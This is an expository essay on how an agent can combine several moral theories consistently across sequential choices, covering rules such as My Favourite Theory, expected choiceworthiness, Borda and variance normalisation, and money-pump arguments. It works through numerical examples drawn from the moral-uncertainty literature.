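# Dynamic consistency when an agent combines several moral theories over time

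## What does it mean to combine moral theories consistently over time?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one morally ought to do, rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if Alice knows exactly what the money would do in either case, she may have to choose without knowing whether she has a duty to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

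Theologians argued about such cases in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the problem late in the twentieth century, and in earnest after Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden do not think it is a real problem, because they hold that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth, not on her moral beliefs. Many others find this hard to accept, since people have only their uncertain moral beliefs to go on, and they have proposed a range of rules for choosing based on those beliefs.

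Most of these rules determine which of the currently available options an agent should take. But agents choose repeatedly, and early choices affect which options they have later. A rule that looks sensible at every step can still lead an agent through a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards (a value pump), or into a plan that scores lower than another available plan on every theory the agent takes seriously.

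### Credence, choiceworthiness and the missing exchange rate

An agent's credence in a moral theory is its degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the theory is correct. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option. Some theories only rank options. Kantianism, for instance, sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, and gives no meaning to the claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Other theories also compare the sizes of differences, so that the step from option A to option B can be twice the step from B to C. Choiceworthiness in such a theory is on an interval scale, which has an arbitrary zero and unit. Multiplying all the theory's scores by a positive number and adding a constant therefore gives scores that represent the same theory.

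An agent who combines two theories has a problem if each theory's unit is arbitrary, because nothing in the theories fixes how much a unit of one is worth in units of the other. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares theories to currencies. The difficulty is finding an exchange rate that isn't arbitrary, not the lack of a master scale of moral value, since pounds and yen can be exchanged without a world currency. For example, total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being and average utilitarianism by the average. Setting one unit of the sum equal to one unit of the average would make the average view count for almost nothing in most choices, and any other rate looks just as arbitrary.

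If we set the exchange rate between two moral theories using a case on which they agree, the rate can depend on which case we pick. MacAskill and his co-authors tried this approach with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give each of two people nine more years of life. On both theories, saving both people is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving the second person might serve as a common unit. Let the prioritarian value of a life be the square root of its length. If both people have lived 16 years so far, saving the second is worth √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism, a rate of nine to one. If they have lived 64 years, it is worth only about half a unit on prioritarianism but still 9 on utilitarianism, so the rate nearly doubles.

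### The rules, on one example

A small case from Gustafsson shows how the main rules differ. The agent has credence 0.6 in theory 1 and 0.4 in theory 2, and its menu (the set of options open to it) contains only Up and Down.

| | Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Theory 2 (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 |
| Down | 4 | 4 |

Under **My Favourite Theory**, the agent follows the theory in which it has the most credence. That is theory 1, so the agent goes Up. Gustafsson thinks many people do this, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and acting accordingly. A known weakness is that the verdict depends on how one counts theories. MacAskill and his co-authors imagine someone with 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism. She would follow utilitarianism even though she is almost certain it is false.

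**My Favourite Option** avoids the counting problem because the agent takes the option most likely to be right, no matter which theories make it right. Up is right with probability 0.6, so the agent again chooses Up. The size of the stakes doesn't affect the choice under either rule, even though Up is better by one unit on theory 1 and worse by three on theory 2.

**Maximising expected choiceworthiness** does take account of that. Under this rule, the agent multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by their credence in the theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. If a unit is worth the same on both theories, Up gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and Down gets 4, so the agent goes Down. But if one unit on theory 1 is worth k units on theory 2, the rule can't rank the two options without a value for k. Compared with Down, Up gains 0.6k and loses 0.4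 × 3 = 1.2, so it wins whenever k is more than 2.

MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule, where an exchange rate exists, by analogy with ordinary risk. In their example, Sophie is sure that she must not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or what personhood requires. If factual and moral doubt called for different treatment, she might have strong reason to find out which kind she has before deciding whether to eat chicken. That seems bizarre, and the simplest way to avoid it is to use expected value for both.

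The remaining rules are meant to work without an exchange rate. Under the **Borda rule**, which comes from voting theory, an option's score on a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and the agent weights these scores by credence. **Normalisation** keeps the theories' numbers but rescales them so that some feature is equal across theories. Lockhart proposed equalising the range, the distance from the worst option to the best. MacAskill and his co-authors prefer the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because they think it comes closest to giving equally credible theories equal influence. In either version, the agent must measure the range or variance over some set of options, which may be the menu or every conceivable option.

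When the options are Up and Down, range normalisation gives each theory's better option a score of 1 and its worse option 0, while variance normalisation gives them +1 and −1. Theory 2's larger stakes therefore no longer affect the result, and the theory with more credence determines the choice. The same is true of any two-option menu where two theories disagree, so Borda, range and variance all pick Up, as do the two "favourite" rules.

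Borda and range normalisation can give different results once there is a third option. Suppose one theory scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and an equally credible theory scores them at 0, 90 and 100. Borda gives a three-way tie. Range normalisation gives B 0.9 and gives A and C 0.5 each, because B is nearly the best on both theories. MacAskill and his co-authors conclude that Borda discards information whenever theories supply more than a ranking, and they reserve it for theories that supply only a ranking.

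Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model the theories as parties to a negotiation. The **Nash bargaining solution** is the option that maximises the credence-weighted product of the theories' gains over a fallback called the disagreement point. For the case in hand that product is

(gain on theory 1)^0.6 × (gain on theory 2)^0.4.

The agent may also randomise between options. Suppose the fallback is the worst available score on each theory, which is 4 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2. If the agent goes Up with probability q, the gains are q and 3(1 − q), and their credence-weighted product peaks at q = 0.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two theories, two options and this fallback, the answer is always a lottery with probabilities proportional to the credences in the theories. The factor of 3 does not affect the answer, and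 neither would a factor of 3,000, so the method needs no exchange rate between the theories.

But the bargaining is only a metaphor, and no fact settles what would happen if "negotiations" broke down. The agent's choice can depend on which fallback we assume. Suppose the fallback is an outcome worth 0 on both scales as they stand in the table, perhaps doing nothing. The product is then about 2.6 for Up and 4 for Down, and no lottery does better than Down, so the agent goes Down for certain.

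| Rule | Up | Down | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | best on theory 1 | – | Up |
| My Favourite Option (probability of being right) | 0.6 | 0.4 | Up |
| Expected choiceworthiness, face value | 3.4 | 4 | Down |
| Borda | 0.2 | −0.2 | Up |
| Range normalisation | 0.6 | 0.4 | Up |
| Variance normalisation | 0.2 | −0.2 | Up |
| Nash bargaining, worst-case fallback | – | – | Up with probability 0.6 |

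### Several choices in a row

A table with one row per option can represent a single decision, but theorists represent a series of decisions as a tree. At a choice node, the agent picks one of the available branches, while at a chance node, events outside the agent's control determine which branch comes next. A policy, which philosophers usually call a plan, specifies what to do at every point the agent might reach. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that actually occurs. A single policy can produce many trajectories because chance nodes can have different outcomes.

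The usual introduction to the subject is the story of Ulysses, as told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. As he sails towards the Sirens, Ulysses would most like to hear them without being tied up and then go home. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, with some humiliation, and his last is to stay on the island for good. But he can predict that if he is unbound when he hears the song, he will want to stay.

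A naive chooser treats all paths as open, picks whichever looks best now, and re-plans at each step. A naive Ulysses sails unbound, meaning to continue home, and never leaves the island. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices, works backwards from them, and rules out the paths it would not follow. A sophisticated Ulysses sees that he would not sail past the island unbound, so he chooses to be tied to the mast. A resolute chooser adopts a policy at the start and keeps to it even when a fresh evaluation would favour something else.

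Defenders of resolute choice, such as Edward McClennen, mostly have in mind agents whose decision rule itself produces the change of mind, rather than agents like Ulysses, whose attitudes are transformed by the Sirens' song. Rules for moral uncertainty can produce such a change without any outside influence on the agent's attitudes. In a two-step example, the agent can first go on to the choice between Up and Down, stop early, or do nothing. At each step it uses range normalisation over the options still open to it, and its credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 throughout.

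| Policy | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Normalised score at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on, then Up | 5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Go on, then Down | 4 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Stop early | 3 | 4 | 0.76 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At the outset, the best policy is to go on and then choose Down. Once the agent has gone on, it can no longer stop early or do nothing, so the ranges shrink to the two remaining options, and Up beats Down by 0.6 to 0.4. A naive agent therefore plans to choose Down but ends up choosing Up. A sophisticated agent predicts this, compares Up at 0.60 with stopping early at 0.76, and stops early, although it prefers Down, which is better than stopping early on theory 1 and no worse on theory 2. A resolute agent goes on and chooses Down.

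This agent lacks dynamic consistency because it changed its mind between the two steps without learning anything. An agent is dynamically consistent if it still prefers its original plan when the time comes to act, unless it has learned something the plan did not allow for. Good plans often allow for learning. For example, an agent waiting for a new argument can plan to go Up if the argument supports theory 1 and Down if it supports theory 2. When its credences shift and it acts accordingly, it is following its plan.

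The agent could restore consistency by keeping the first step's scale at the second step. Down would then still score 0.88 against 0.60. But the agent would be choosing Down partly because doing nothing, which is no longer an option, scored so badly on theory 1. That violates separability, the principle that a choice should not depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson finds it implausible that such options should matter to a morally conscientious person. Others may be less sure, particularly when an earlier promise or a forgone alternative seems to matter morally in itself.

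Expected choiceworthiness with a fixed exchange rate avoids the conflict. If the theories' numbers are taken at face value, going on and then choosing Down scores 4 at the outset, while ending at Up and stopping early each score 3.4. At the second step, Down still scores 4 and Up 3.4. The drawback is that this rule needs an exchange rate between the theories. My Favourite Theory also avoids the conflict in this case, since it favours Up throughout, so avoiding the conflict does not by itself show that a rule gives good advice.

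A general result by the economist Peter Hammond explains the success of expected value. Hammond showed that only a fully Bayesian agent can plan to pursue any path through a decision tree that it judges best at the start. Such an agent maximises expected utility and revises its credences by conditionalisation, so after learning a fact, its new credences equal its old credences given that fact. Hammond's argument assumes a sophisticated chooser, an assumption that McClennen and the economist Mark Machina reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the assumption because it is hard to say what choosing against one's own all-things-considered preferences would amount to. If an agent cares about honouring its commitments, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes. The entry also suggests that resolute theorists may have a different model in mind, in which the later "choice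 points" are not really free choices.

Researchers who build artificial agents usually describe sequential choice with a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The notes *(Sequential) decision problems* define "Markov" to mean that two histories ending in the same state lead to the same probabilities and rewards from there on. For example, a robot in a corridor needs to know only its current position. In the simplest case, a policy is a table that assigns an action to each state. To represent several moral theories, a designer can give each theory its own reward.

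This framework can hide a problem for a resolute agent. Suppose the agent planned to take Down and now faces the choice between Up and Down. If the state records only the two options, a policy that depends only on the state cannot take the plan into account. The designer has to include the plan, or whatever part of the history matters, in the state.

Both models also assume that someone can list the branches or states in advance, which real agents often cannot do. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers truncated trees, in which the agent cuts off branches it cannot follow and assigns a subjective value to whatever lies beyond the cut. For a morally uncertain agent, that value would have to represent the later verdicts of every theory, and an observer could mistake an error in it for a change of mind.

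### What counts as an option

Philosophers' rules for combining moral theories generally do not specify whether they apply to single steps or to whole courses of action. MacAskill and colleagues define their rules over "options", which can be acts, plans, or anything else an agent can choose and morally assess. They accept that their account can yield cyclic preferences across different sets of options, and they treat whether an agent should look ahead and choose the best sequence as a separate issue. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a LessWrong post, also separates how to score gambles from how earlier and later choices relate, though it adds that theorems connect the two. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* is an exception, because it builds time into the rule itself through contracts between theories about the future and provisions for credences that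 change.

The question needs an answer because the answer can change what the agent chooses. In the two-step case, an agent using range normalisation chooses Down if it applies the method once to the four policies, but Up if it reapplies the method at the second step.

With the Nash solution, even the difference between scoring a policy and scoring a trajectory matters. In the earlier single choice between Up and Down, the policy of going Up with probability 0.6 has expected gains over the worst-case fallback of 0.6 on theory 1 and 1.2 on theory 2. Their weighted product is about 0.79, the highest available. But every trajectory the policy produces ends either at Up, which gains nothing on theory 2, or at Down, which gains nothing on theory 1, so the product for each trajectory is zero.

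## Can voting on one decision at a time lead an agent in a circle?

My Favourite Option, the Borda rule, range normalisation and variance normalisation all chose Up over Down in the example with two theories. They also agree with more theories, provided the menu has only two options and no theory ranks them equally. Call the options X and Y, and let p be the agent's total credence in the theories that favour X.

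| Rule | Points per theory (better option, worse option) | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Option | 1, 0 | p | 1 − p |
| Borda | +1, −1 | 2p − 1 | 1 − 2p |
| Range normalisation | 1, 0 | p | 1 − p |
| Variance normalisation | +1, −1 | 2p − 1 | 1 − 2p |

Variance normalisation gives +1 and −1 because two options always lie equally far from their mean. Under every rule in the table, X wins exactly when p is more than one half. On a two-option menu, then, each of these rules is a majority vote weighted by the agent's credence in each theory. Under My Favourite Theory, by contrast, an agent with credence 0.4 in one theory and 0.2 in each of three others follows the first theory even when the other three all favour the opposite option.

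In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described a defect in majority voting. One majority can favour A over B, another B over C, and a third C over A. An agent that votes on each pair of options as it comes up can therefore end up back at its first option, having used up resources by switching.

### A pump built from three consistent theories

Suppose the agent has credence 1/3 in each of three theories. Option A− is the same as option A except for a small loss that makes it worse on all three theories.

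| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| A− | 9 | −1 | 4 |

The agent starts with A, and someone offers to swap it for C. Theories 2 and 3 favour C, so the vote is two thirds to one third, and the agent accepts. The agent is then offered B for C, which theories 1 and 2 favour, and finally A− for B, which theories 1 and 3 favour. After three swaps, each favoured by theories with two thirds of the agent's credence, the agent holds A−, which every theory ranks below A. If the losses stay small, the agent will accept the same series of swaps again.

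Each theory here ranks the options consistently, so the circle comes from how the agent combines them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a political version, in which a dedicated democrat prefers whatever most people prefer. If a third of the population holds each of these three rankings, the democrat's preferences run in a circle.

The pump depends on the order of the options, not on the sizes of the differences between them. If the agent took the numbers in the table at face value and maximised expected choiceworthiness, A, B and C would each score 5 and A− would score 4. The agent might make the first two swaps, because it would be indifferent to them, but it would refuse the last. Borda also avoids the pump if the agent applies it once to all four possible final holdings, since A then comes first with a score of 1 and A− comes last with −1.

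The pattern can arise without contrived theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jason, a sales manager choosing among three job applicants. A is a single mother with no other job prospects, B is the best qualified, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other options. Jason has 30 per cent credence in a form of virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30 per cent in a non-consequentialist view that ranks them B, C, A, and 40 per cent in a consequentialist view that ranks them C, A, B. If he compares them two at a time, C beats A by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and A beats B by 70 to 30. He could replace A with C, C with B, and B with A, and end up hiring his original choice after a delay that is bad according to all three views.

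### Following a single theory

In 2014, Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory partly on the ground that it escapes such pumps. An agent that consults the same theory at every swap accepts only options that theory ranks higher. If the ranking is transitive (whenever X is above Y and Y above Z, X is above Z), a series of such swaps can only move the agent up the ranking. With credence slightly above 1/3 in theory 1, the agent would refuse to give up A for C. This protection depends only on the theory's own ranking, so it doesn't require an exchange rate. My Favourite Option lacks this protection because, when there are only two options, it is one of the voting rules.

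The protection depends on the favourite staying the same. Suppose the agent has most credence in theory 2 and swaps A for C. It then reads an argument that makes theory 1 its favourite, and swaps C for A−. It followed its favourite theory at each step but ended up with something worse than A according to all three theories. This need not be a fault. A person who sells a house, learns that a railway station will open nearby, and buys the house back at a higher price also pays to return to where she started, and nobody could have exploited her without already knowing about the station. Changes that the agent can foresee are more troublesome, and they led Gustafsson to turn against My Favourite Theory in 2022.

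Ties cause a related difficulty. An agent with credence of exactly 1/3 in each theory has no favourite, and if it broke the tie afresh at each swap, it could end up back where it started. Gustafsson and Torpman's fuller versions of the rule include provisions for ties.

The favourite theory must also be consistent itself, and population ethics offers a plausible example of one that is not. Many people think that a large population of excellent lives would be improved by adding very many extra people whose lives are just worth living, and improved again by levelling everyone's well-being so that the total rises and the worst-off gain. Yet they also think the original population better than the enormous, levelled one, in which every life is barely worth living. An agent whose favourite theory contained all three rankings could go round that circle without any moral uncertainty. Gustafsson replies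 that the fault in such a case lies in the theory, not in the rule of following it. That seems a fair defence of the rule, but it means that My Favourite Theory guarantees only as much consistency as the favourite theory already has.

### Counting theories

An agent has to know what counts as a single theory before it can identify its favourite. Suppose it has credence 0.4 in theory 1 and 0.3 in each of the other two, and so keeps A. Someone then points out that theory 1 comes in two versions, and the agent divides its credence equally between them. Theories 2 and 3 now lead with 0.3 each, and both rank C above A, so the agent has reason to swap A for C even though it has received no evidence against theory 1.

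Gustafsson and Torpman suggested that an agent should count two theories as one if and only if it is certain that it will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. MacAskill objected that this test does not help the person in the earlier example whose credence is spread over many versions of prioritarianism. Those versions might disagree about some future choice, so the test counts them separately and utilitarianism remains her favourite. She must then follow utilitarianism today even if every version of prioritarianism recommends the same alternative.

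Gustafsson replies that if the objection rests on the idea that she should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on My Favourite Option, which is vulnerable to the pump. If the objection is instead that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and that grouping can be used in My Favourite Theory. A more modest objection is that a theory with only tiny credence should never determine what she should do. Gustafsson regards this as a weaker form of My Favourite Option and compares it to requiring a supermajority in an election, which makes voting paradoxes rarer but does not eliminate them.

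MacAskill and colleagues also face a counting problem, because splitting one option into several can change a Borda score. They solve it by giving each option a share of a fixed total, so that the parts of a divided option together count as much as the whole. They see no way to do the same for My Favourite Theory. When a theory is divided into versions, the credences in those versions already add up to the credence in the whole, but the rule depends only on the largest single credence.

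Gustafsson and Torpman's test also has an awkward consequence for choices over time. Suppose the agent has credence 0.3 in each of two versions of theory 1 and 0.4 in theory 2, and the two versions disagree only about a case that might come up this year. This year, theory 2 has the highest credence, so the agent swaps A for C. In January the disputed case can no longer arise, so the two versions merge into one theory with credence 0.6, and the agent swaps C for A−. Its credences never changed, and it could have predicted both swaps. An agent that looked ahead would have refused the first swap, because theory 2 also ranks A above A−.

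### Looking ahead

Foresight also blocks the original three-swap pump. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, which means it predicts its later choices and reasons back from them. At the third offer, it would swap B for A−. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore lead to A−, so the agent keeps C, which theories 2 and 3 rank above A−. The first offer is then a choice between A and C, and the same two theories rank C higher. The agent makes the first swap, refuses the second, and ends with C, so it avoids an outcome that every theory ranks below A.

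But an agent that looks ahead can still lose money in a different sequence of offers. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) describes one in which the payment comes first. The agent again starts with A. It can pay a small sum to keep A, which leaves it with A−. If it refuses, it can swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, it can swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the sequence. An agent that votes among the three theories would reason backward from the last offer as follows.

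| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | Theories in favour of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | 2 and 3 |
| Second | B | C | 1 and 2 |
| First | A− | B | 1 and 3 |

The agent could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but it correctly predicts that it would not refuse them all, so it pays at once. If its votes continue to favour each option over the next by some margin, a longer sequence with prices one cent apart can extract any sum. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe one that costs the agent just over a million dollars.

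An earlier money pump by Rabinowicz also worked against backward induction, by repeating any offer the agent refused. Critics could object that it required the agent to trust its own future rationality even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. Someone who has just made an irrational choice might well doubt that her next one will be rational. The newer pump makes a weaker assumption: an agent that has acted rationally so far will continue to do so, and expects to. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. The agent would then still trust itself to choose rationally at the second offer. Refusing that offer would be irrational, because it would lead to C when B was available, so the agent would take B. But two thirds of its credence favours A− over B, so refusing the first offer could not have been rational.

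### Does a pump show that anything is wrong?

MacAskill and colleagues consider value pumps as an objection to using Borda or variance voting on one menu at a time, and find such arguments "of dubious cogency". They rely on Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016), which proposes that an agent with cyclic preferences should regulate itself. Before acting, the agent works out which final results would be acceptable if it could choose directly among all the available plans. It then avoids, where it can, any step that might lead to an unacceptable result.

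Every option in a circle loses to another, so the agent needs a test of acceptability that an option can pass despite losing to another. On one such test, an option is unacceptable if some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. A beats A− by a unanimous vote and also beats B, the only option A− beats. So A− is unacceptable, while A, B and C all pass. The self-regulating agent therefore refuses to pay at the first offer and keeps its money.

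Gustafsson answers that the reasoning that made payment rational still applies, because the agent expects to end with B if it refuses, and its own vote favours A− over B. Ahmed responds that self-regulating agents avoid exploitation even if backward induction implies that they are irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he wants to know whether cyclic preferences are rational, not whether they lead to losses. But Ahmed's point is highly relevant to an agent that wants to avoid needless moral losses. Refusing to pay goes against one vote but prevents an outcome that every theory ranks below A.

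Gustafsson's other answer is a pump meant to catch self-regulating agents too. The agent holds a lottery ticket that will give it A, B or C with equal probability. It can swap the ticket for one whose prizes are all slightly worse. If it refuses, then after the draw it can exchange its prize for the option that beats it in the circle, at twice the loss. It would exchange A for C, B for A, or C for B. With the scores in the table above and a loss of one unit each time, the theories agree completely:

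| Course | Expected value on each of the three theories |
|---|---|
| Keep the ticket and then the prize | 5 |
| Accept the worse ticket | 4 |
| Keep the ticket and then exchange the prize | 3 |

The agent predicts that it will exchange any prize it wins, because theories holding two thirds of its credence will favour doing so. It is therefore effectively choosing between 4 and 3. Neither result would be acceptable in a direct choice among all plans, so self-regulation cannot lead the agent to an acceptable one, and the agent takes the worse ticket. If it could commit to keeping its prize, it would have 5 on every theory.

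The case against cyclic voting still rests on disputable premises. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether being exploitable shows that an agent is irrational. In his book, Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free, and that rational preferences must never force an agent to do this in any possible situation. On this view, it doesn't matter how unlikely the agent is to meet someone offering these swaps, because its rationality should not depend on luck. Gustafsson also assumes separability, without which an agent could plan to refuse every offer, keep to that plan whatever its later votes favoured, and end up with A.

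Another way to avoid the circle is to describe the options more finely. John Broome imagines someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but would choose mountaineering over staying at home because staying at home would then be cowardly. The circle disappears if staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice count as different outcomes. Gustafsson accepts this treatment, but only where it is rational to care about the difference. Without that restriction, an agent could excuse any series of choices by relabelling its results. The restriction seems right for moral theories too. If a theory holds that breaking off an agreed swap is a betrayal, its ranking should reflect that. The pump with three theories works when none of them ranks A, B or C differently depending on how the agent came to hold it.

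### A parallel case: leaving out what one cannot judge

Circles also arise for an agent with a single moral theory if it is deeply uncertain about consequences. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, start with the difficulty of comparing two charities whose effects on the far future are obscure. They represent the agent's uncertainty by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. One option is clearly better for a group if it is at least as good for that group on every probability in the range, and better on some. When neither option is clearly better overall, their preferred rule is for the agent to find the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom a clear comparison is possible, and to follow the verdicts for those groups if the verdicts do not conflict. The agent brackets, or sets aside, the people for whom it has no idea which option is better.

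In their example there are two beneficiaries and an event that might have any probability from 0 to 1.

| Option | Value for persons 1 and 2 if the event happens | Value for persons 1 and 2 if not |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| b | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| c | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

Person 2 might do far better or far worse with a than with b, so the agent brackets person 2, considers only person 1, and prefers a. It prefers b to c for the same reason. But person 2 does better with c than with a whatever happens, and by enough to outweigh person 1's loss, so the agent brackets no one and prefers c. Its preferences form a cycle because it considers different people in different comparisons, so the money pump that takes payment first works against it.

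Kollin and colleagues avoid the pump by ranking plans in two stages. First, they discard infeasible plans, meaning those the agent would at some point have a clear reason to abandon for another plan it could carry through. This stage uses only clear comparisons that include everyone. Second, they apply bracketing to the plans that remain. In the sequence above, keeping a to the end is infeasible because c is clearly better when the last offer comes. Paying for a− is also infeasible, because the agent could carry through a plan that gives it c, which is clearly better. The two remaining plans are taking b and waiting for c. Bracketing favours b, so the agent refuses to pay and then takes b.

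The same method prevents any pump of this kind, because the first stage rules out any plan that ends in a clearly worse version of what the agent could have kept. But bracketing alone ranks a− above b, so the agent must sometimes act against the pairwise ranking that its rule was designed to provide. Kollin and colleagues reply that clear comparisons should take precedence. They accept a minor violation of separability, and they doubt that their version is the best, because it may not recommend gathering information that would make more comparisons clear.

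Their paper concerns uncertain consequences, not rival moral theories, but an agent could try a similar method with the three theories. It would first discard any plan that every theory ranks below another available plan, then vote only on the rest. In the original pump, this would rule out making all three swaps, because every theory ranks A above A−. The agent could still be left with the plan of swapping A for C and C for B, then stopping. But once it holds B, a new vote favours A− by two to one. To stop at B, the agent would have to refuse the last swap because A− is worse than A, even though A is no longer available.

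## Why does a theory's influence change when the options change?

When there are only two options, each theory has one difference in value between them. Range and variance normalisation rescale that difference to the same size for every theory, so the choice works like a vote. With three or more options, the size of a difference matters, but only relative to the theory's other differences on the same menu. An option the agent would never choose can therefore change how much a theory counts in the choice between two others.

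Suppose a theory gives n options the scores x₁ to xₙ, with mean m. Its variance is

σ² = [(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] / n,

and its standard deviation, σ, is the square root of that. To normalise, the agent replaces each score x with (x − m)/σ, so that every theory has a variance of 1. (It leaves alone any theory that scores all the options equally, since such a theory cannot affect the choice.) It then picks the option with the highest credence-weighted sum.

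Subtracting the mean never changes which option wins, but dividing by σ can, because it makes one unit on theory 1 count for as much as σ₂/σ₁ units on theory 2. An agent that measures the standard deviations over its current menu resets this exchange rate at every decision.

### The case for variance

Rescaling is meant to give theories with equal credence equal influence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call this the principle of equal say and argue that range normalisation violates it. They imagine a woman with 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. Her other 1 per cent is in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all acts into two classes, permissible and wrong. Range normalisation gives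 the two theories the same range over everything she might do, so a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one. She should then refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family, and would still have to refuse if her credence in absolutism were only one in a hundred million. Equalising the variance instead gives the absolutist theory less weight, because that theory places almost every option at one extreme or the other and so has a large variance for its range.

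Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also give two formal arguments. The first is geometrical. With two options, A and B, we can plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are its scores for A and B. Theories that score A and B equally lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on the choice, so a theory's distance from the line is a natural measure of its influence. A theory that scores A and B at −4 and 1 is five times as far from the line as one that scores them at 3 and 4. For any finite number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so theories with equal variance have equal influence.

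This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we instead add up the differences option by option, the argument supports equalising the average distance from the median. If we count only the largest difference, it supports equalising the range. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors concede that the straight-line measure is not obviously the correct one.

The second argument borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose we don't know how an agent will divide its credence, and we add a tiny amount to its credence in one theory. By how much does this improve the agent's expected decision, as that theory measures improvement? Under some assumptions about our ignorance, variance normalisation is the only method that makes the answer the same for every theory. (If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and ignore how much the change is worth, we should equalise the average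 difference between pairs of options instead.)

But the proof averages over all the decisions the agent might face, so it supports equal influence in the long run. A theory can still have little influence on a particular choice if, according to that theory, little is at stake. The proof gives no reason to equalise the variance separately on every menu.

### A proposal that nobody would fund

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem with an example about grants. Abdullah runs a philanthropic programme and receives four applications. He divides his credence between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. We will assume he divides it equally.

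| Proposal | Theory 1 (all species) | Theory 2 (humans only) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| 3. Local eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| 4. Migraine research that injects rats with huge numbers of randomly chosen chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Neither theory ranks the migraine research first. The cash transfers and the disease programme are better on both theories, and the leaflets are far better on theory 1 and no worse on theory 2. Yet including the migraine research among the options greatly changes the scale of theory 1.

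| | σ on theory 1 | σ on theory 2 | Value of one theory 1 unit in theory 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals 1 to 3 | 4.08 | 4.50 | 1.10 |
| All four proposals | 28.37 | 4.76 | 0.17 |

The combined scores are as follows.

| Proposal | With three on the menu | With four on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cash transfers | −0.20 | **0.75** |
| 2. Leaflets | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| 3. Disease programme | **0.30** | 0.73 |
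| 4. Migraine research | – | −1.36 |

Abdullah funds the disease programme when he has three proposals, but switches to the cash transfers when the migraine research is added. Compared with the cash transfers, the disease programme is five units better on theory 1 and one unit worse on theory 2, so it wins only if the exchange rate is above 0.2 units on theory 2 per unit on theory 1. The migraine research stretches theory 1's scale about sevenfold and hardly affects theory 2's, which pushes the rate below 0.2. Adding a proposal that would severely harm rats therefore makes animals' interests count for less in the choice among the other three. Range normalisation produces the same reversal, as its rate falls from 1 to 1/7.

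Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it very plausible that Abdullah should choose among the first three proposals as he would have without the fourth. They are less sure about the stronger principle that removing any losing option should leave the choice unchanged. Some bargaining theorists reject that principle because what a party will settle for may reasonably depend on the best result it could have had. That defence does not apply to the migraine research, which is not the best result on either theory.

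### Reversing a plan

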